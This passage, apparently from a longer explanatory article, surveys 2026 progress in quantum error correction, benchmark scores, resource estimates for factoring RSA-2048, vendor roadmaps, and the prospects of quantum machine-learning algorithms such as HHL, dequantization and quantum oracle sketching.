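Google passed the error-correction threshold in December 2024 with its Willow chip. It used the surface code, which needs connections only between neighbouring qubits on a grid. The error per round fell by a factor of 2.14 with each increase in code distance, from 3 to 5 to 7, which was the first clear evidence that a larger surface code performs better. At distance 7, one logical qubit took 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of about 0.14% per round, or one error in about 700 rounds, which makes it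 of little use for computing.

Quantinuum reported much lower error rates in October 2026. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) describe storing one logical qubit on Helios for 20 rounds at a time. They used a colour code, which needs fewer qubits than a surface code of the same distance but more complicated checks.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs of 20 rounds | Failures | Logical error per round |
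|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10^-4 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10^-6 |

The fitted value of Λ is about 12. Increasing the distance from 3 to 5 cut errors 14-fold, and increasing it from 5 to 7 cut them about eightfold, but the second figure is based on only three failures. With so few, the error rate at distance 7 could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 in a million. It is still hundreds of times lower than Willow's error rate per round.

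Part of the improvement came from correcting leakage, which occurs when an ion leaves the two energy levels used for computing. A leaked ion can spoil every gate it takes part in. Laser pulses that return leaked ions to those levels cut the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. Two-qubit gates now cause 43% of the remaining errors, and idle or moving ions cause 36%.

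These were memory tests, which measure only how well a logical qubit keeps its state. The group also ran random sequences of two-qubit logical Clifford gates, an easier kind of gate, and found errors of 7 × 10^-4 per gate at distance 3 and 7 × 10^-5 at distance 5. Helios has too few qubits for two distance-7 blocks, so the group could not test two-qubit gates at distance 7, where the lowest error rate in the table was measured.

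Error correction also requires decoding, which means interpreting the syndromes. Lavasani and colleagues did this after the experiments had finished, but in a real computation the next gate often depends on the result. The group also trained two neural networks as decoders. These take a few hundred microseconds per round, about ten times faster than Helios produces syndromes, so decoding speed no longer looks like an obstacle, at least for ion machines. The networks made somewhat more mistakes at distance 5 than the slower method did.

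Another Quantinuum group used fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) encoded two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, not counting those used for checks. Random two-qubit Clifford operations failed 2.8 times in 10,000 on the logical qubits and 12 times in 10,000 on bare qubits. The group got this improvement without discarding any runs.

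### Why T gates cost the most

Clifford gates include the Hadamard, the CNOT and the S gate, which multiplies *b* by the imaginary number *i*. Circuits made only of Clifford gates can create a lot of entanglement, but a classical computer can simulate them quickly, even with thousands of qubits, by tracking a short list of the state's symmetries instead of 2^*n* amplitudes. A quantum computer therefore needs at least one other kind of gate to be useful. The usual choice is the T gate, which turns the phase of *b* by 45 degrees, half as far as the S gate does.

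In the colour code, a machine can perform every Clifford gate by applying simple gates to the physical qubits one by one, or in pairs across two blocks. One faulty gate then damages at most one qubit in each block, which the code can correct. Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved in 2009 that no error-correcting code allows a complete set of gates to work this way. In most codes, the T gate is the one that doesn't.

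Error-corrected quantum computers can apply a T gate using a magic state. They prepare a spare logical qubit in this state, check it, and then use a CNOT and a measurement to apply the gate to the data. Preparation takes substantial resources because the first attempt is too noisy. Distillation combines 15 noisy magic states into one better one, while cultivation starts with a small code and discards the state if any check fails. Google demonstrated cultivation on its Willow processor in October 2026. According to Quantum Brief, the experiment kept about 8% of attempts and reached an error of about 1 in 10,000, roughly 40 times lower than without cultivation.

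Factoring needs much better magic states than that. Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, cite a factoring circuit with 7 × 10^8 Toffoli gates, each of which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. At about four T gates per Toffoli, the circuit needs 2.8 × 10^9 T gates. For a 61% chance that no T gate fails during a run, each gate could fail at most about twice in 10 billion times. The error rate of Google's cultivated states would have to fall by a factor of more than 500,000.

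Rotations by arbitrary angles, which make up much of the circuits in quantum machine learning, require even more operations with error correction. A bare qubit needs only one pulse per rotation, but Proctor and colleagues expect an error-corrected machine to build each rotation from dozens of T or Toffoli gates, each of which takes tens or hundreds of physical operations.

### Detecting errors and discarding runs

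A quantum computer can also detect errors without correcting them. It discards every run in which a check fails and keeps the rest, which is called post-selection. This takes few extra qubits because the checks only have to show that an error occurred, not where.

IBM and the University of Chicago used this method for a much-publicized experiment. In its July announcement, IBM (2026) reported running 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits and called the computation "beyond the practical reach of classical computers". The task was to sample from the output of a random circuit, which has no practical use but should be hard to simulate.

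Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) soon simulated that version on classical hardware. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, they calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37.3 minutes on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The quantum computer had taken 16.1 minutes. Because the qubits formed an open line, Manabe and colleagues could work along it from one end, storing only the links between one qubit and the next, whereas a direct simulation would store 2^70 amplitudes and step forward in time. The circuit had 70 layers of gates, half of which linked any given pair of neighbouring qubits, so 2^35 numbers were enough. The number of T gates did not affect the computing resources needed.

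The IBM and Chicago researchers, with Manabe's group as co-authors, then joined the line into a ring. A ring has no free end to start from, so the shortcut has to keep track of two sets of links, which roughly doubles the exponent. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the new circuit, which has 64 logical qubits, 73 layers and 314 T gates. It runs on 76 physical qubits, 12 of which are used for checking. Manabe and colleagues say the circuit is beyond the exact methods they considered, but a better method may exist, as it did for the first version.

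The experiment's best feature is how Martiel and colleagues measured its accuracy. Fidelity is the probability that the machine's state would pass a perfect test for the correct state, but nobody can run that test directly for a hard circuit. They first ran the circuit without its T gates, which left only Clifford gates and let them check the output, and measured a fidelity of 0.38. They had placed the T gates so as not to disturb the error checks, and simulations showed that adding them could lower the fidelity by only about 0.01. Allowing for uncertainty, they concluded that the full circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349.

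Discarding every run that failed a check raised the fidelity 131-fold, but only about one run in 2,600 passed them all. Collecting 1,389 samples took about 3.6 million runs and 14.5 minutes. At the same error rate, a circuit twice as long would pass about once in 7 million runs, and collecting as many samples would take nearly a month. A circuit three times as long would take almost two centuries. Error correction avoids this problem because the machine repairs errors and continues the same run.

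IBM's announcement calls the method "error correction", but the paper describes error detection and says that it cannot scale indefinitely. The T gates also added practically no noise, because on IBM's hardware a T gate is only a shift in the timing reference for later pulses, whereas a fully error-corrected machine would have needed 314 magic states for them.

Dasu and colleagues defend a milder form of post-selection, in which they correct some errors and discard a run only when they detect an error they cannot correct. In a test with four logical qubits, raising the code distance from 2 to 4 increased the share of runs that survived each round from 94.5% to 97.2%. If that trend continued at larger distances, discards would become rare. At the largest size they tested, 48 logical qubits in 80 physical ones, 62% of runs survived a round. At that rate, fewer than 1% would survive ten rounds.

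### A common measure of size and speed

Comparing these machines by qubit count is misleading, since 156 superconducting qubits can be less capable than 56 ions. Proctor and colleagues proposed a common test, QUOPS, in September 2026. It uses random circuits that alternate layers of single-qubit rotations and CNOTs. Each rotation adds 1 to a circuit's size and each CNOT adds 2. A machine passes at a given size if its polarization, a measure of accuracy close to fidelity, averages at least 61%. Its score is the largest size it passes, counting only circuits whose size is between the square and the cube of the number of qubits used. The test also gives a speed, reduced to account for the extra runs that inaccurate circuits need.

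| Machine | Qubits used in best circuit | QUOPS | QUOPS per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 6 | 216 | 2.0 × 10^7 |
| IBM Boston | 6 | 204 | 3.1 × 10^5 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 12 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | 4 logical | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed to factor RSA-2048 in five days | 1,399 logical | about 2.5 × 10^8 | about 5,700 |

Helios can run circuits seven times larger than Willow's, but Willow is about 66,000 times faster on circuits of the same size. Willow runs its largest circuit in around 11 microseconds, while Helios takes about 5 seconds to run its own largest.

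The scores agree reasonably well with the error rates measured for single gates. A size of 1,504 corresponds to 376 CNOTs, and if these cause nearly all the errors, each fails about 0.13% of the time, which is between the two figures for Helios given earlier. Willow's 216 corresponds to 54 CNOTs, each failing about 0.9% of the time, because a CNOT between distant qubits on the grid takes several physical gates. The test therefore gives higher scores to machines that can connect any two qubits, and many of its designers work at Quantinuum, which makes such machines. An algorithm laid out to suit a grid would narrow the gap.

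Error correction lowered Helios's score on this test from 1,504 to 40. The corrected version used the Steane code, which stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones and has distance 3. Logical qubits on the same machine outperform bare ones at storage and Clifford gates, so the likely cause of the drop is the rotations, which the corrected version has to build from T gates. Proctor and colleagues chose the code for its simplicity and say Helios could do better with a different one. They had already raised the score from 24 to 40 with better magic states and other changes to the method.

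Error mitigation can also get more from bare qubits, by running a circuit many times and using statistics to estimate the noise-free result. With up to 10,000 times as many runs, Helios could reach about 20,000 QUOPS, according to an estimate based partly on extrapolation. Its speed would fall to 0.29 QUOPS per second, so one usable result would take about 20 hours.

Factoring RSA-2048 needs a score about 170,000 times higher than Helios's. Quantinuum's scores have doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's about every 2.1 years, and at those rates they would reach the required score around 2050 and 2070, respectively. But qubits without error correction can't sustain that growth long enough, because their score can't go much above 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the physical error rate. Proctor and colleagues would be surprised if their scores went far past 10,000. They estimate that 20 to 30 logical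 qubits made from 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones could comfortably exceed that, and from then on progress should depend on error correction and could be much faster.

It would still take a large machine. In their projections, a grid of 50,000 qubits with error rates of 0.1% scores about 270,000. A fully connected machine of 10,000 qubits with a two-qubit error rate of 0.01%, about an eighth of Helios's, scores 2.2 million. Both scores are at least 100 times too low for factoring.

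### How large a useful machine must be

The estimated size of a quantum computer capable of factoring has fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would need 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week. Both estimates assume a physical error rate of about 0.1% and one round of error correction per microsecond. Sharma and Lau reduced the number of gates further in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026).

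| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | superconducting grid | under 1 million | under a week |
| Sharma and Lau, smaller machine | superconducting grid | 997,000 | 2.7 days |
| Sharma and Lau, faster machine | superconducting grid | 3.2 million | 16 hours |
| Sharma and Lau, Pinnacle design | long-range connections | 110,000 | 6 days |
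| Cat-qubit design, October 2026 | superconducting cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.1 days |

Every row in the table describes a machine that nobody has built. Better algorithms and error-correcting codes account for the fall in the estimates since 2019, and the smallest estimates depend on the most demanding hardware. The Pinnacle design uses codes that store several logical qubits in one block, which requires connections between distant qubits. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) gives an estimate of 120,820 qubits, each with eight fixed connections, twice as many connections per qubit as on Willow.

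Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress bit flips, so the error-correcting code has to deal only with phase errors. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) assume in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that bit flips never happen. That is a strong assumption for a three-day run, and correcting bit flips would take more qubits.

Sharma and Lau's figures also show that the circuit with the fewest gates is not always the fastest. Their circuit with the fewest gates uses 2,998 logical qubits and takes 26 hours on the superconducting grid. A slightly smaller circuit with about 1.5% more gates takes 16 hours because it spends less time looking up numbers in tables.

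Some designs that need few qubits could be too slow to be practical. A team led by Madelyn Cain estimated in 2026 that about 10,000 neutral atoms would be enough to run Shor's algorithm. Two of the team's designs read from a memory into a compact processor. In Sharma and Lau's tuned versions of these, factoring RSA-2048 would take 25 years with one and 110 years with the other. A more parallel design would take 97 days.

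Trapped ions face the same problem. Suppose a logical qubit may fail only once in 10^12 rounds. If Λ stayed at 2.14, Willow's surface code would need distance 63 and about 7,900 physical qubits for each logical one. At Λ = 12, Helios's colour code would need distance 21 and about 660. But if each round takes a few thousand times longer on the ion machine than on a superconducting chip, a calculation that takes 2.7 days on the chip would take 20 years or more on the ion machine, unless it can be done there in fewer rounds.

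### What companies plan to build

IBM has published the most detailed timetable. Ramesh (2026) reports in *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor* that the company's next processor, Nighthawk r3, will have 520 qubits. IBM (2026) says the processor will execute 10,000 operations accurately. In 2027 the company plans to connect two of these processors, giving more than 1,000 qubits. The 10,000 operations are not comparable with IBM Boston's 204 QUOPS, because IBM counts gates in circuits it chooses itself.

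IBM plans to build an error-corrected machine called Starling in 2029, with about 200 logical qubits and a goal of 100 million operations (EconoTimes, *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*). Even if IBM delivers on time, Starling would be too small to factor RSA-2048, which takes about seven times as many logical qubits and, in Toffoli gates alone, seven times as many operations. It would also be too small for a standard problem in chemistry, calculating an energy level of FeMoco, the metal cluster that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. That calculation takes 1,459 logical qubits and 10^9 Toffoli gates by the estimate that Proctor and colleagues use.

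Google's targets, which have no dates, include a logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million and a machine with a million physical qubits. In October, Helios came within about a factor of five of that error rate.

*Neural atom quantum computing roadmap* (Pires, 2026) names QuEra, Atom Computing and Pasqal as leaders among neutral-atom companies. In June 2026, QuEra and Amazon's cloud division announced a plan to reach fault-tolerant computing within two years, according to *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Wheatley, 2026). "Fault-tolerant" describes how a machine handles errors and sets no minimum size. The Steane-code circuits on Helios, for example, were already fault-tolerant, with a score of 40.

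Past roadmaps are a weak guide to whether companies will meet these dates. Quantum Brief lists 50 milestones, of which companies have delivered 27 and missed two, with 21 still to come. But for many of the delivered milestones, including Willow, the list gives the same date for the announcement and the achievement, so they don't show that a company met a target it had set in advance. Some roadmaps schedule scientifically important results for the early 2030s. Proctor and colleagues calculate that meeting those dates would require QUOPS scores to grow about four times faster than they have since 2018.

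## Quantum algorithms that learn from classical data

To be useful for AI, even a large, error-corrected quantum computer would need algorithms that make up for its slowness. Most proposals start from linear algebra, because fitting a simple model to data often means solving a large set of linear equations. The amplitudes of 30 qubits can represent about a billion unknowns, but it is difficult to load ordinary data into those amplitudes and get useful answers out.

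### The HHL algorithm

Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published HHL, the best-known quantum algorithm for linear equations, in 2009. Given a matrix *A* and a vector *b*, it solves *Ax* = *b*, but it starts with *b* encoded in the amplitudes of a quantum state and ends with a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of *x*.

HHL relies on eigenvectors, the directions in which *A* stretches a vector without turning it. If *A* stretches an eigenvector by *λ*, solving the equation means dividing that part of *b* by *λ*. The algorithm has four steps:

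1. Prepare the state *b*.
2. Let the state evolve as if *A* described the energy of a physical system. Each eigenvector's phase turns at a rate that depends on its *λ*, and a routine called phase estimation writes *λ* into a second set of qubits.
3. Rotate one extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is *C*/*λ*, where *C* is no larger than the smallest *λ*.
4. Undo step 2 and measure the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold *x*. If it is 0, start again.

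Suppose *A* has two eigenvectors with *λ* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, and *b* has an amplitude of 0.71 in each. With *C* = 0.1, step 3 turns these amplitudes into 0.071 and 0.71, which is the correct ratio, and the measurement succeeds about half the time. If *b* consisted only of the first eigenvector, the measurement would succeed once in 100 attempts. The ratio of the largest *λ* to the smallest is the condition number *κ*, which also limits the analog circuits that solve equations.

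For *N* equations with at most *s* nonzero coefficients each, and an error of *ε*, the running time is roughly

log(*N*) × *s*² × *κ*² / *ε*

A classical program needs at least *N* steps to write down the unknowns. The running times of later quantum algorithms depend less steeply on *κ* and *ε*. Harrow and colleagues also proved that a classical algorithm with the same scaling could simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which few theorists think possible.

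In a 2015 essay, *Read the fine print*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed four conditions for the logarithmic scaling:

- The computer can prepare *b* quickly.
- It can carry out the evolution in step 2 quickly, which usually means that *A* is sparse (mostly zeros) and its entries are easy to look up.
- The condition number grows slowly with *N*.
- The user needs only a summary of *x*, such as its overlap with another vector.

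Failing any one of these can cancel the exponential speed-up.

### Loading data and reading answers

Loading is a particular problem in machine learning, because the data are usually long lists of numbers that no short formula can generate. Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would solve it by taking a superposition of addresses and returning a superposition of their contents, whereas ordinary memory reads one address at a time. Nobody has built a large QRAM. In the best fault-tolerant design known, the number of qubits multiplied by the time they are in use grows in proportion to the number of entries, according to *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

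A circuit can do the same job with few qubits by going through the table entry by entry. In the simplest version, each look-up takes about one Toffoli gate per entry. One look-up in a table of a billion entries would then take about a billion Toffoli gates, more than the 700 million in the whole RSA-2048 factoring circuit. A QRAM with more qubits would answer faster, but classical processors would have to keep correcting errors in all of them. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues argue in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that those processors could often solve the original problem themselves.

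Readout has a firmer limit, because Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that measuring *n* qubits yields at most *n* bits of information. With 30 qubits, recording even one bit about each of the billion amplitudes would take more than 33 million runs of the algorithm. HHL is therefore better suited to questions with short answers, such as which of two classes a new item belongs to.

### Dequantization

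In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash proposed a quantum algorithm that recommends products from a table of customers' past choices. Its running time grew only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size. Aaronson's post *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* describes the algorithm as arguably the strongest candidate at the time for an exponential speed-up of a real machine-learning task. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that was also exponentially faster than earlier classical ones.

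Tang's method depends on giving the classical computer comparable access to the data. Kerenidis and Prakash had assumed the data was stored in a tree of partial sums, from which a quantum computer could prepare states quickly. A classical program can use the same tree to pick entries at random, with probabilities equal to their squares. For the vector (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8), the squares of the entries add up to 0.2 in the left half and 0.8 in the right, so the program goes right 80% of the time. It then picks the last entry 80% of the time, for an overall probability of 64%, which is 0.8².

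Such samples are enough to estimate the overlap of two vectors with many entries, *x* and *y*, each of length 1. The program picks an entry *i* with probability *x*_i² and records *y*_i/*x*_i. For example, if *x* is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8) and *y* is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the recorded values are 2.5, 1.25, 1.25 and 0.625, with probabilities of 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their average is 0.9, the exact overlap. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is at most 0.01, however many entries the vectors have. A quantum computer that estimates the overlap by repeated measurement therefore has no exponential advantage.

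Tang and others extended this approach, called dequantization, to principal component analysis (finding the directions in which data vary most), low-rank linear equations and eventually a general framework for quantum linear algebra. The running time of these algorithms depends on *ρ*, the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. If a matrix stretches 100 perpendicular directions equally and maps the rest to zero, *ρ* = 10. When *ρ*, the condition number and the required accuracy are all modest, the exponential quantum speed-up disappears.

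Quantum algorithms still have a smaller speed-up. With *κ* and *ε* fixed, those with QRAM need about *ρ* queries, while the best dequantized algorithms need about *ρ*⁴. For *ρ* = 1,000, that is about a thousand queries compared with a trillion, ignoring constant factors. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some matrices no classical algorithm with this kind of access can do substantially better than *ρ*⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the paper's main result.

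But the theorem's bound does not include the steps needed to build the memory. In the hard cases, the matrix has about *ρ*⁴ entries, so loading it takes about as many steps as the classical algorithm makes queries. The speed-up could be worthwhile only if the same matrix were used for many problems and the QRAM needed few resources to run.

Dequantization can also rest on an unfair comparison. *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (2021) proves that classical algorithms with sampling access can sometimes be exponentially faster than quantum algorithms that receive only copies of a quantum state. Giving classical algorithms that access may therefore be too generous when the data come from a quantum experiment. The comparison seems fair for film reviews or web pages, because both kinds of algorithm need the data loaded first. As Tang notes in *An overview of quantum-inspired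 classical sampling* (2019), preparing the input states could be slow enough to cancel the quantum algorithm's advantage.

HHL still has an exponential speed-up for sparse matrices with a high rank and a low condition number. It is hard to find a practical problem that has such a matrix, a quick way to load *b* and a short answer. According to *quantum advantage on classical data real progress real caveats*, Babbush and colleagues wrote in 2025, when HHL had more than 4,000 citations, that they knew of no paper identifying a promising real-world use of it with a more than quadratic speed-up.

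### When a quadratic speed-up breaks even

Grover's search algorithm replaces *n*² classical steps with about *n* quantum ones, and many proposals for faster learning use it as a component. Whether this helps depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a quantum step takes 10 milliseconds and a classical step 1 nanosecond. Ten milliseconds is not especially slow, because one step of a search evaluates a whole function, which takes many error-corrected gates. The two machines finish together when

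*n* × 10⁻² seconds = *n*² × 10⁻⁹ seconds

so *n* = 10⁷. The classical computer takes 10¹⁴ steps, and both take 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. On any smaller problem, the classical computer wins.

With 1,000 classical processors, *n* rises to 10¹⁰ and the break-even time to 10⁸ seconds, about three years. Extra quantum computers help less, because 100 of them speed up a Grover search only tenfold. Larger speed-ups break even much sooner:

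| Speed-up | Break-even, one classical processor | Break-even, 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (*n*² steps become *n*) | 28 hours | 3 years |
| Cubic (*n*³ become *n*) | 32 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Quartic (*n*⁴ become *n*) | 2 seconds | 22 seconds |

Even 1,000 processors at this speed are far slower than an AI accelerator. If each classical step took 1,000 4-bit operations, one Nvidia Rubin at its peak would complete 3.5 × 10¹³ steps per second, and a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up would have to run for about 110 years to catch up.

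Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated in 2021 that quadratic speed-ups will not give early error-corrected machines an advantage over classical computers unless the overhead of error correction falls substantially. Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite both papers to explain why their fourth-power gap matters, and Babbush's group would consider such a gap much more promising than a quadratic one. The table shows why, but it assumes that a quantum step takes 10 milliseconds regardless of how much data it has to look up.

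A much larger speed-up requires some structure in the problem, as an AI-generated proof confirmed in November 2026. The proof settled a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, which Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The chance that a quantum algorithm outputs "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, and its degree is at most twice the number of queries. The conjecture is that if this chance varies appreciably from input to input, at least one bit must noticeably influence it. A classical program can then look up influential bits one after another until it can predict the answer for most inputs.

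Quantum algorithms therefore can't decide a yes-or-no property of random bits with superpolynomially fewer queries than a classical algorithm that only has to be right on most inputs. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, stresses that the result concerns how often an algorithm reads its input. Factoring is unaffected because it has structure that a quantum algorithm can exploit. Photographs and text aren't random either, but nobody has found structure in them that would give a quantum algorithm such an advantage.

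### Quantum oracle sketching

Zhao and colleagues took a different approach to loading in April 2026. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM and aims to save memory instead of time. An oracle is the operation through which a quantum algorithm consults its data. For a table that assigns 0 or 1 to each of *N* items, the oracle flips the sign of the amplitude of every item marked 1. Oracle sketching builds this operation from randomly chosen items:

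1. A sample arrives, consisting of an item and its value.
2. If the value is 1, the computer turns the phase of that item's amplitude by *πN*/*M*, where *M* is the planned number of samples. If the value is 0, it does nothing.
3. It discards the sample and waits for the next.
4. After *M* samples, each item has come up about *M*/*N* times, so the phase of each item marked 1 has turned by about *π*, which flips its sign.

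With 1,000 items and 100,000 samples, each item appears about 100 times, give or take 10, so a typical phase is off by about 10%. These errors are equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaged over many possible sequences of samples, their effect is proportional to the square of the phase error, or *N*/*M* for *N* items and *M* samples. A general analysis of random operations would give a much larger error, *N*²/*M*. Oracle sketching avoids this larger error because the rotations for different items act on separate amplitudes.

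An algorithm that consults its data *Q* times needs a fresh oracle each time. To keep the total error below *ε*, each oracle's error must be below *ε*/*Q*, which takes about *NQ*/*ε* samples. The total is

*M* ≈ *NQ*²/*ε*

so the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this.

The same idea, with more elaborate operations, loads vectors and sparse matrices. A quantum algorithm based on HHL then prepares a state that represents the trained model. To extract the model, the computer repeatedly prepares the state, measures it in randomly chosen ways and stores the results. These results, called a classical shadow, are enough to estimate many properties of the state later. Zhao and colleagues adapted the technique to also preserve signs, which determine the class of a new item. The result is a small classical model that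 runs without a quantum computer.

### The classification theorem

The main theorem for machine learning concerns a linear classifier. Each of *N* items has a list of *D* features, such as the words in a review, and a label of +1 or −1. Training finds weights *w* that minimize

‖*Xw* − *y*‖² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

where *X* is the table of features, *y* the list of labels, and *λ* sets a penalty on large weights. The classifier labels a new item by the sign of its weighted sum of features. According to the theorem, a quantum computer whose size grows as a power of log *D* can do this from about *N* samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. No classical machine whose memory grows only as *D*^0.99 can, and the exponent can be any constant below 1.

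The result requires that most features of each item be zero, that the equations have a low condition number once the penalty is included, and that the new item not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. Under these conditions, the result does not depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike the speed-up for factoring, and it would hold even if the classical machine had unlimited time.

The proof rests on how much a small machine can remember. In the hard cases, each useful fact is spread over several blocks of about *N* samples, so a classical machine has to remember part of one block until it reads the next. With *S* bits of memory, it carries at most *S* bits across each boundary, or *S* × *M*/*N* bits over *M* samples. If the problem requires *Q*_C classical queries, the machine must carry at least about that many bits. With the number of samples that the quantum machine uses,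 this gives

*S* ≥ *Q*_C / *Q*², up to a constant factor

A quadratic speed-up saves no memory by this formula, because *Q*² then equals *Q*_C. The theorem instead uses Forrelation, the problem of estimating how closely one function matches the Fourier transform of another. Solving it takes a constant number of quantum queries but nearly *N* classical ones. Zhao and colleagues showed that a general-purpose classifier could be used to solve Forrelation, so the classifier must have enough memory to solve it.

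That argument covers the worst case. The quantum algorithm works on any data that meet the conditions, but a classical program might need far less memory on film reviews than on data built to be difficult. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods on real data.

### Film reviews and RNA

One test classified film reviews from the Internet Movie Database as positive or negative, and another classified blood cells by gene activity. The group also reduced each data set to its first principal component. Oracle sketching matched the performance of the classical methods with fewer than 60 logical qubits, using about four orders of magnitude less memory than the streaming methods tested and about six orders less than methods that store the whole data set.

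The group did not simulate the quantum circuits, which would have been too large. Because the quantum algorithm provably converges to the exact solution, they solved the equations classically and used those scores. The experiments therefore measured how much accuracy the classical methods lose when memory is short. The qubit count comes from a formula:

qubits = 2 × log₂(*N* + 2*D*) + log₂(*s* + 1) + 3

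where *s* is the largest number of nonzero features in any item or of items sharing any feature, and each logarithm rounds up. Suppose there are 500,000 items and 500,000 features, *s* is 1,000, and the average item has 100 nonzero features. The formula gives 55 qubits. A classical streaming program would store 500,000 weights, about 9,000 times as many numbers, and a program that kept the whole table would store 50 million, about 900,000 times as many.

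This comparison treats one logical qubit as equal to one stored number. At 32 bits each, 500,000 numbers take 2 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. The 55 logical qubits would take roughly 36,000 to 430,000 physical qubits, based on the 660 to 7,900 physical qubits per logical qubit calculated earlier for very low error rates. The saving could matter only for data sets far larger than these.

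The tests also required the quantum computer to label only one new item. To label another, it would have to start again with fresh samples, unless it built the classical shadow, a step the tests left out.

### The cost in time and accuracy

Oracle sketching does not make training faster. The quantum computer must process every sample, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues say that a classical machine with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice, because classical gates are faster.

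The difference could be very large. For a table of a million items, an algorithm that makes 100 queries and a total error of 0.1, the formula gives 10¹¹ samples before constant factors. At 10 milliseconds per update, that would take about 32 years. To keep the total probability of failure below 0.1, each update could fail at most about once in 10¹² times. *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), a preprint from QDR Labs, derives the same scaling for the tolerable noise, *ε*²/(*NQ*²), and criticizes the resource accounting behind the 60-qubit figure. Zhao and colleagues point out that many of the updates could run in parallel, but this would presumably need more qubits, and the method is meant to use few.

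No one has run the method on a quantum computer. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) found that a small version, with nine qubits and 1,024 samples of DNA data, needed about a million CNOT gates. Combining repeated updates to the same item cut this to 398,000. Quantinuum's Helios can run about 376 CNOTs before errors spoil the result, so even the reduced circuit is about a thousand times too large. Better compilation would probably help, since the design uses around 1,000 CNOTs for each update.

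Markidis also had to collect the samples and build the circuit beforehand, which gives up the memory saving. To keep that saving, a quantum computer would have to accept new data during a run while preserving its state, but most current systems run finished circuits in batches. However, in a noise-free simulation with 32 DNA sequences, 8,192 samples were enough to match sequences from the same family 99% of the time, although the data contained 16,288 fragments. A task may therefore need fewer samples than it takes to build an accurate oracle.

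*quantum advantage on classical data real progress real caveats* makes several of these objections and adds that the classical baselines were general-purpose methods, not programs tuned to each data set. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by testing two adaptive programs that learn which features to keep. These programs improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes and 0.2 points at the largest, and still needed orders of magnitude more memory than the quantum method. Zhao and colleagues leave tuned programs to future work.

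In the Quantum Frontiers post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made from every atom in the observable universe, but adds that this would take a data set and a processing time on the same scale. Zhao also concedes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. Linear classifiers and principal components are much simpler than those models. In 2018, the neural language model ULMFiT passed 95% accuracy on the same kind of film reviews.

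Zhao suggests particle physics as a better use, because the Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes of data per hour and has to discard nearly all of it. At one petabyte per hour, or about 280 gigabytes per second, a quantum computer would have 3.6 microseconds to process each collision if a collision took up a megabyte. That is only enough time for three or four rounds of error correction on a superconducting machine, so the computer would need to be far faster, or highly parallel, to keep up.

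### Questions that arrive after the data

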